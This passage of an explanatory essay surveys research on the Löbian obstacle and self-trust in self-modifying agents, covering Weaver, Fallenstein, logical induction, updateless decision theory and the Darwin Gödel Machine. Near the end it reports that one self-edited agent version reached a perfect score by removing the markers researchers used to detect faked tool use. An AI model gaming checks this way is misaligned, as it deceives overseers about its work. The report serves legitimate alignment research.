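Demski calls the third test the AI suicide problem. An agent that must prove its future behaviour safe, and can't do so for an exact copy of itself, will want to replace itself whenever it examines its own code. Waterfall agents do this at every step, because each must hand over to an agent with the next theory. Model polymorphism passes the test, since the agent can leave its code alone. Yudkowsky argued that it still fails the test in spirit, because the agent trusts its future self only because that self is in the future, when κ has gone down by one.

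Nik Weaver had already proposed a simple answer to the notebook problem. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he suggested programming a machine so that whenever it would act on φ, it also acts on "φ is provable", on "it is provable that φ is provable", and so on. The machine acts as if it had inferred φ from these statements, but it doesn't actually infer φ, because doing so would make its theory inconsistent. An agent that finds a theorem in its notebook can then use it.

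Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) describes a weakness in this proposal. Suppose a theorem prover displays a statement after establishing it at any number of layers of "it is provable that". An agent watching the screen knows there is some number of layers but not what the number is, and it can't act without a specific number, so it fails the imitation test. Such an agent can't overcome the original Löbian obstacle either, because its successor hasn't found a proof yet and the agent can't know how many layers that proof will have.

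Fallenstein thought the agent might be right to hold back. In a parable set in a world with an infinite past, a young mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, accepted it from an earlier advisor, and so on without end. Everyone has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem. To prevent this, some quantity has to decrease along the chain of trust so that the chain ends at someone who proved the theorem. In Weaver's scheme, that quantity is the number of layers. If a prover displays a theorem with the number 1,585, the original proof is at most 1,585 links away.

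A commenter on Demski's post made a similar objection to the imitation test, arguing that an agent ought to fail it. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tells an agent which action the agent is about to take. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it, even though the action could be anything. Demski accepted the point and amended the test so that the copy must have made its own decision or belong to a chain of copies that begins with one that did. The amended test is fair because some agent has checked the action, but none of the designs passes it.

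The table gives Demski's verdicts, with a dash where he gave none for that design. For the notebook test, he said only that most designs fail.

| Design | Löbian obstacle | Procrastination paradox | Imitation | Notebook | Not replacing itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's waterfall | passes | fails | fails | – | fails |
| Consistency waterfall | passes | passes | fails | – | fails |
| Model polymorphism | passes | passes | fails | – | passes (Yudkowsky disagreed) |
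| Weaver's simple proposal | fails | – | fails | passes | – |

Weaver didn't think his simple proposal was enough, because a machine might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half. It could act if it proved either half, but it has no permission to act on the combined statement. His fuller proposal adds a predicate for *assertible*, meaning that a perfect rational justification exists. If φ is true, then φ is assertible. A machine using this system can also prove that every theorem of the system is assertible. Both halves therefore lead to "φ is assertible", so a machine with permission to act on assertible statements can take the action.

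The drawback is that the system has no rule that whatever is assertible is true, since such a rule would make it inconsistent. It also lacks the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so it can't assume that a statement is either assertible or not. Weaver proved that the system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, provided that the theory it starts from is sound. In a later paper, *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proved the consistency of a system that combines assertibility with a truth predicate.

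### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Their code builds a copy of HOL inside HOL and proves, in the outer HOL, theorems of the form "if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true."

Gödel's theorem implies that HOL can't do this unaided, so they assumed that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by collecting all their subsets or by combining fewer than that many of them. A set of that size can contain a model of the inner HOL, a collection of objects in which its axioms are true. Anything the inner HOL proves is true in the model, and the software shows that φ means the same thing inside the model and outside it.

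Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version, including the part that decides on replacements. The system accepts a new version only with a proof that, for every t, the version is safe for t updates if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The outer HOL needs one more cardinal than the inner one to infer from this proof that the new version is safe. But the current system also has one more update ahead of it than the new version does, so it needs to be safe for t + 1 updates given t + 1 cardinals, which is the same standard it applied to the new version. The extra update offsets the extra cardinal, much as the parent's extra step offset the drop from κ to κ − 1.

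To conclude that the first version is safe for any number of updates, one must assume that there are arbitrarily long nests of these cardinals. Set theorists study stronger assumptions that imply this, but it is a lot to assume for a safety proof.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reported that writing the software had exposed difficulties that the theory had not predicted. The worst came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier system that supported such a tower of reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer also noted that the researchers had not verified any self-updating program and did not seem to have written a proof checker that could run inside HOL. Kumar led a follow-on project, which Soares described in September 2016 as slow going because HOL needed more development.

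### Changing the logic of belief

All these designs work around Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of belief so that the theorem no longer follows. Philosophers and game theorists often use a logic in which an agent never believes a contradiction and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to belief as well as to proof. The agent is certain that it believes no contradictions, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction.

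Ahrenbach drops the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it, along with the corresponding rule for knowledge. This removes the step in the proof of Löb's theorem from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". One of the two resulting logics lets an agent believe φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The other requires only that its evidence leave that possibility open. In both, an agent can know that whatever it knows is true, which is the kind of statement that A1 could not prove about its own theory.

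In exchange, the agent sometimes knows something without knowing that it knows it. That is plausibly true of people, but agents that rely on proofs can't make the same trade, because a provable statement is always provably provable. Neither logic has an axiom that the agent's beliefs are true. Ahrenbach thought that a cautious agent should not believe that everything it believes is knowledge. A parent that knows what its successor will believe, but not what it will know, still has no general reason to think the successor will be right.

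## Does any of this apply to agents that do not rely on proofs?

Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real AI systems would run entirely on proofs. When MIRI released their 2015 report, it said it hoped that work on proof-based agents would lead to insights about more realistic ones. A realistic agent has to act on probabilities, and the model of parent and successor fails when probabilities are added in the simplest way.

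### A good bet at the wrong time

Suppose the agent no longer needs a proof that an action achieves its goal, and instead acts whenever the expected payoff is at least the $20 it gets for doing nothing. In an example adapted from MIRI's work, an action pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The expected payoff is $30, so the agent takes the action.

Now suppose the successor has one part that suggests actions and another that checks them. The parent trusts the checker but not the suggester. The suggester can see the coin and suggests the action only on tails. The checker can't see the coin, so it approves the action every time. The successor gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, or $15 on average. It would have done better to do nothing, even though every action it took met the standard.

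An expected payoff is an average over several cases, and a suggester who knows more than the agent can pick the bad ones. This can't happen with a sound proof. If one shows that 2 and 6 are the right numbers for the registers, they are right no matter who suggested them or why.

The checker could instead calculate what the action is worth given that the suggester has suggested it. That value is $10, so the checker would refuse. But this calculation requires knowing something about how the suggester chooses, and if the suggester is the clever part of the successor, the checker can't predict its choices in detail. The observer of Deep Blue rated a queen sacrifice more highly after the machine chose it, whereas here the agent should lower its estimate of the action, which it can only know to do if it has some abstract knowledge of the suggester.

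### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Probabilistic reasoning removes one difficulty. Demski and colleagues recount that Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. Armstrong did not show that any probabilistic agent would approve successors like itself.

Two months later Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász released a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, about an agent that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Such an agent can't know all its own probabilities exactly. Let S be the sentence "my probability for S is below 50%". If the agent gives S 40% and knows this, it knows that S is true and should give S 100%. If it gives S 60% and knows this, it knows that S is false and should give S 0%.

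The solution was to let the agent know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. If its probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. The agent then gives S a probability of exactly 50%. It is sure that this probability is within a millionth of 50%, but it can't tell whether it is slightly below 50%. The draft proves that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but the proof gives no practical way to compute one.

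This agent can also put things off forever, as Fallenstein showed in *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014). In a simplified version, the agent wants someone to press a button, and each day it waits if it is at least 90% confident that someone will press it on a later day. On Monday it thinks about how confident it will be on Tuesday:

- If it will be less than 90% confident on Tuesday, it will press the button then. On Monday it is certain of this, so it waits.
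- If it will be at least 90% confident on Tuesday, it is at least as confident on Monday, because any press after Tuesday is also a press after Monday. So it waits.

The same reasoning applies every day, and nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano tried another approach in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They imagined a device that answers questions about the output of any program, including programs that consult the device. With its help, a probabilistic agent can reason about agents like itself without contradiction. But the agent can also ask the device what its successor will do, so it never has to trust a successor it can't predict.

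Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues came closer in *Logical Induction* (2016). A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

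"Logical Induction" includes a theorem about self-trust. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement more than 90%, its present probability for the statement, given that supposition, should also be at least about 90%. If it were consistently much lower, a trader could keep buying tickets cheaply now and selling them to the later self at a profit. So the inductor defers to reasoning it hasn't done yet, whereas A1 could not defer to A0's proofs.

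The theorem covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not decisions or the beliefs of a redesigned successor. It holds only in the long run, with no guarantee of how long that will take. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant judged that the positive results covered only limited kinds of decision procedure. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had shown that an agent will keep its goals if it foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour and judges the consequences by its present goals. Designers therefore don't need to make such an agent dislike all rewrites, which would also discourage harmless ones such as faster code. But the agent in that model can work out the value of every future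 course of action, so it doesn't have to trust reasoning it can't follow.

Demski wanted a similar result for agents that can't foresee their own choices, and looked for it in *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. For example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying would only lose it $10. But before the flip, it would have gained $45 on average by rewriting itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

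In August 2024, the claim that UDT agents would never choose to modify themselves was still a conjecture, and a commenter on *in defense of open minded udt* thought it was probably false. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport tried to fill this gap in their 2025 paper *Understanding Trust* (cited in later work as DHR25), where they present their results as mathematical sketches.

There are two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to all possible observations in one big calculation. It is easy to prove that it has no reason to rewrite itself in a fair world, but it has already made all its decisions, so it isn't really trusting anything. UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, without knowing for certain what it will choose elsewhere. The main theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best action that leaves it as it is. It needs five assumptions:

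1. The agent expects the same payoff from rewriting itself to respond in a certain way as from responding that way by choice, so long as it looks the same from outside.
2. Each rewrite changes the response to only one observation, and can't force another rewrite.
3. The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions it will choose.
4. The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, chosen alone, is also the best when it plans its responses to two observations together.
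5. If the agent plans two responses together and leaves one of them as "whichever is best", it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it could name.

Suppose the agent is considering rewriting itself so that it will turn left tomorrow. By the first assumption, the rewrite is worth no more than choosing to turn left tomorrow. Turning left is worth no more than the best response, which the agent already expects to choose. The agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself. The argument doesn't require the agent to prove that its own proofs are sound, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

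The fifth assumption, *Faith in Joint Argmax*, is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win but couldn't have put an exact value on its next move. The theorem also requires an agent that can reason about its own probabilities, the problem Christiano and colleagues worked on in 2013.

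A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the fifth assumption. An agent that undervalues its own future choice by some amount can prefer a rewrite by at most that amount. The note shows that, under further conditions, this undervaluation shrinks to zero on average for an agent that learns from many repeated decisions. One version of the result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Another version has the agent keep trying every combination of responses forever, though less and less often.

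The agent can explore in this way by trying the new behaviour without changing its code, so it doesn't have to make an irreversible rewrite. But an error that vanishes on average can still occasionally be large, and one bad rewrite might be permanent. The theorem still covers only rewrites that change a single response.

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. Demski has continued the work on trust elsewhere.

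Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe Garrabrant's idea for improving the theorems by letting UDT agents communicate. Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling what happens at AI companies. His page for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. The model addresses when one should trust the other, and so relates to how people decide whether to trust a machine.

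### Would the obstacle ever matter in practice?

In a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, a graduate student with experience of program verification argued that the Löbian obstacle was the wrong place to start, because people predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into it, and engineers routinely prove things about programs even though no method works for every program. An AI could limit itself to rewrites that are easy to check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, then list every move between groups that the new version might cause, even if the list also includes some moves it could not cause. Checking whether those moves could ever lead to a bad group is then a routine calculation.

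A researcher who had attended a MIRI workshop replied that human self-prediction isn't reliable enough. Suppose a computer emulation of a human brain tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. To have a 99% chance of success over a billion changes, it could accept a risk of only about one in 100 billion for each. The researcher expected that an emulation relying on careful human judgement would either lose its values or give up on most of the changes, and knew of no way to be confident enough except formal proof.

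The researcher also thought that checking each rewrite in detail would not be enough. The first AI can't examine the millionth, which will run on principles the first doesn't understand. It has to argue instead that each AI in the chain builds only safe successors, and that argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

The student mainly complained that nobody had given a concrete example. The researcher admitted being unable to describe a real self-rewriting AI that faced the obstacle, but said this was only because nobody knew how to write such an AI. A researcher who co-wrote the 2013 work on probability argued more modestly that people do somehow conclude that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and that no formal theory yet captured that reasoning. This seems the better defence because it doesn't depend on whether future AI systems will use proofs.

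The argument from extreme confidence has another weakness, because even if human judgement isn't reliable enough, proofs may not be either. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who has written about the ethics of AI, pointed out that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities. If a proof assumes that a sensor fails once in a billion uses and it really fails once in a thousand, the conclusion may be wrong even though every step is valid. Yudkowsky's argument for proofs covered only rewrites inside a chip, where this objection is weak, but the objection does apply to what the successor then does in the world.

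*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), by Issa Rice and David Manheim, reviews the wider debate and identifies four arguments for research like MIRI's. The research may be incidentally useful, clear up confusion, allow people to specify a safe AI precisely, or help them predict what AI systems will do. These arguments make partly conflicting claims about where the danger lies. The objection that real AI systems won't use proofs is strong against the hope of a precise specification but much weaker against the hope of clearing up confusion, which was why Soares was not satisfied with a large stock of axioms.

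### Programs that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside its search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its goal and the known properties of its environment. It rewrites its own code only after proving that doing so now has a higher expected payoff than continuing to search.

Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so they used tests instead. Their program is a coding agent that edits its own code. They ran each new version on a set of programming tasks and kept the working versions in an archive, from which later versions could branch. After 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.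 These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Testing avoids the problem of predicting a successor, since one can run it and see what it does. But a successor can score well on a test without behaving as the test's designers intended. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stop pretending that it had used its software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the pretence.

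The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its underlying language model or the procedure that chose which versions to keep. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) criticized self-improving agents in general for relying on rigid processes like these, and argued that agents should learn to evaluate and adapt how they learn. An agent with a fixed selection procedure doesn't need to evaluate whether that procedure is sound, so it doesn't face the Löbian obstacle. The agents Liu and van der Schaar propose would have to judge changes to how they judge changes, so they would need some form of self-trust.

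The computer scientist Nada Amin argued in 2026 for self-improving systems whose changes come with proofs. A separate program can check each proof, so no one has to trust whoever wrote it. If the checker stays fixed, people can decide whether to trust its axioms, and the AI doesn't have to prove that they are sound. If the AI may also replace the checker, it again faces the original problem, because it has to decide whether to trust everything the new checker would accept.

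Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted in 2013 that machines still needed human guidance to prove things about large systems. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major new mathematical results, often with little human help, and computers had checked some of the proofs. Finding proofs is therefore much less of a barrier now, although someone still has to define exactly what makes a rewrite safe. But better proof search can't remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove at all.
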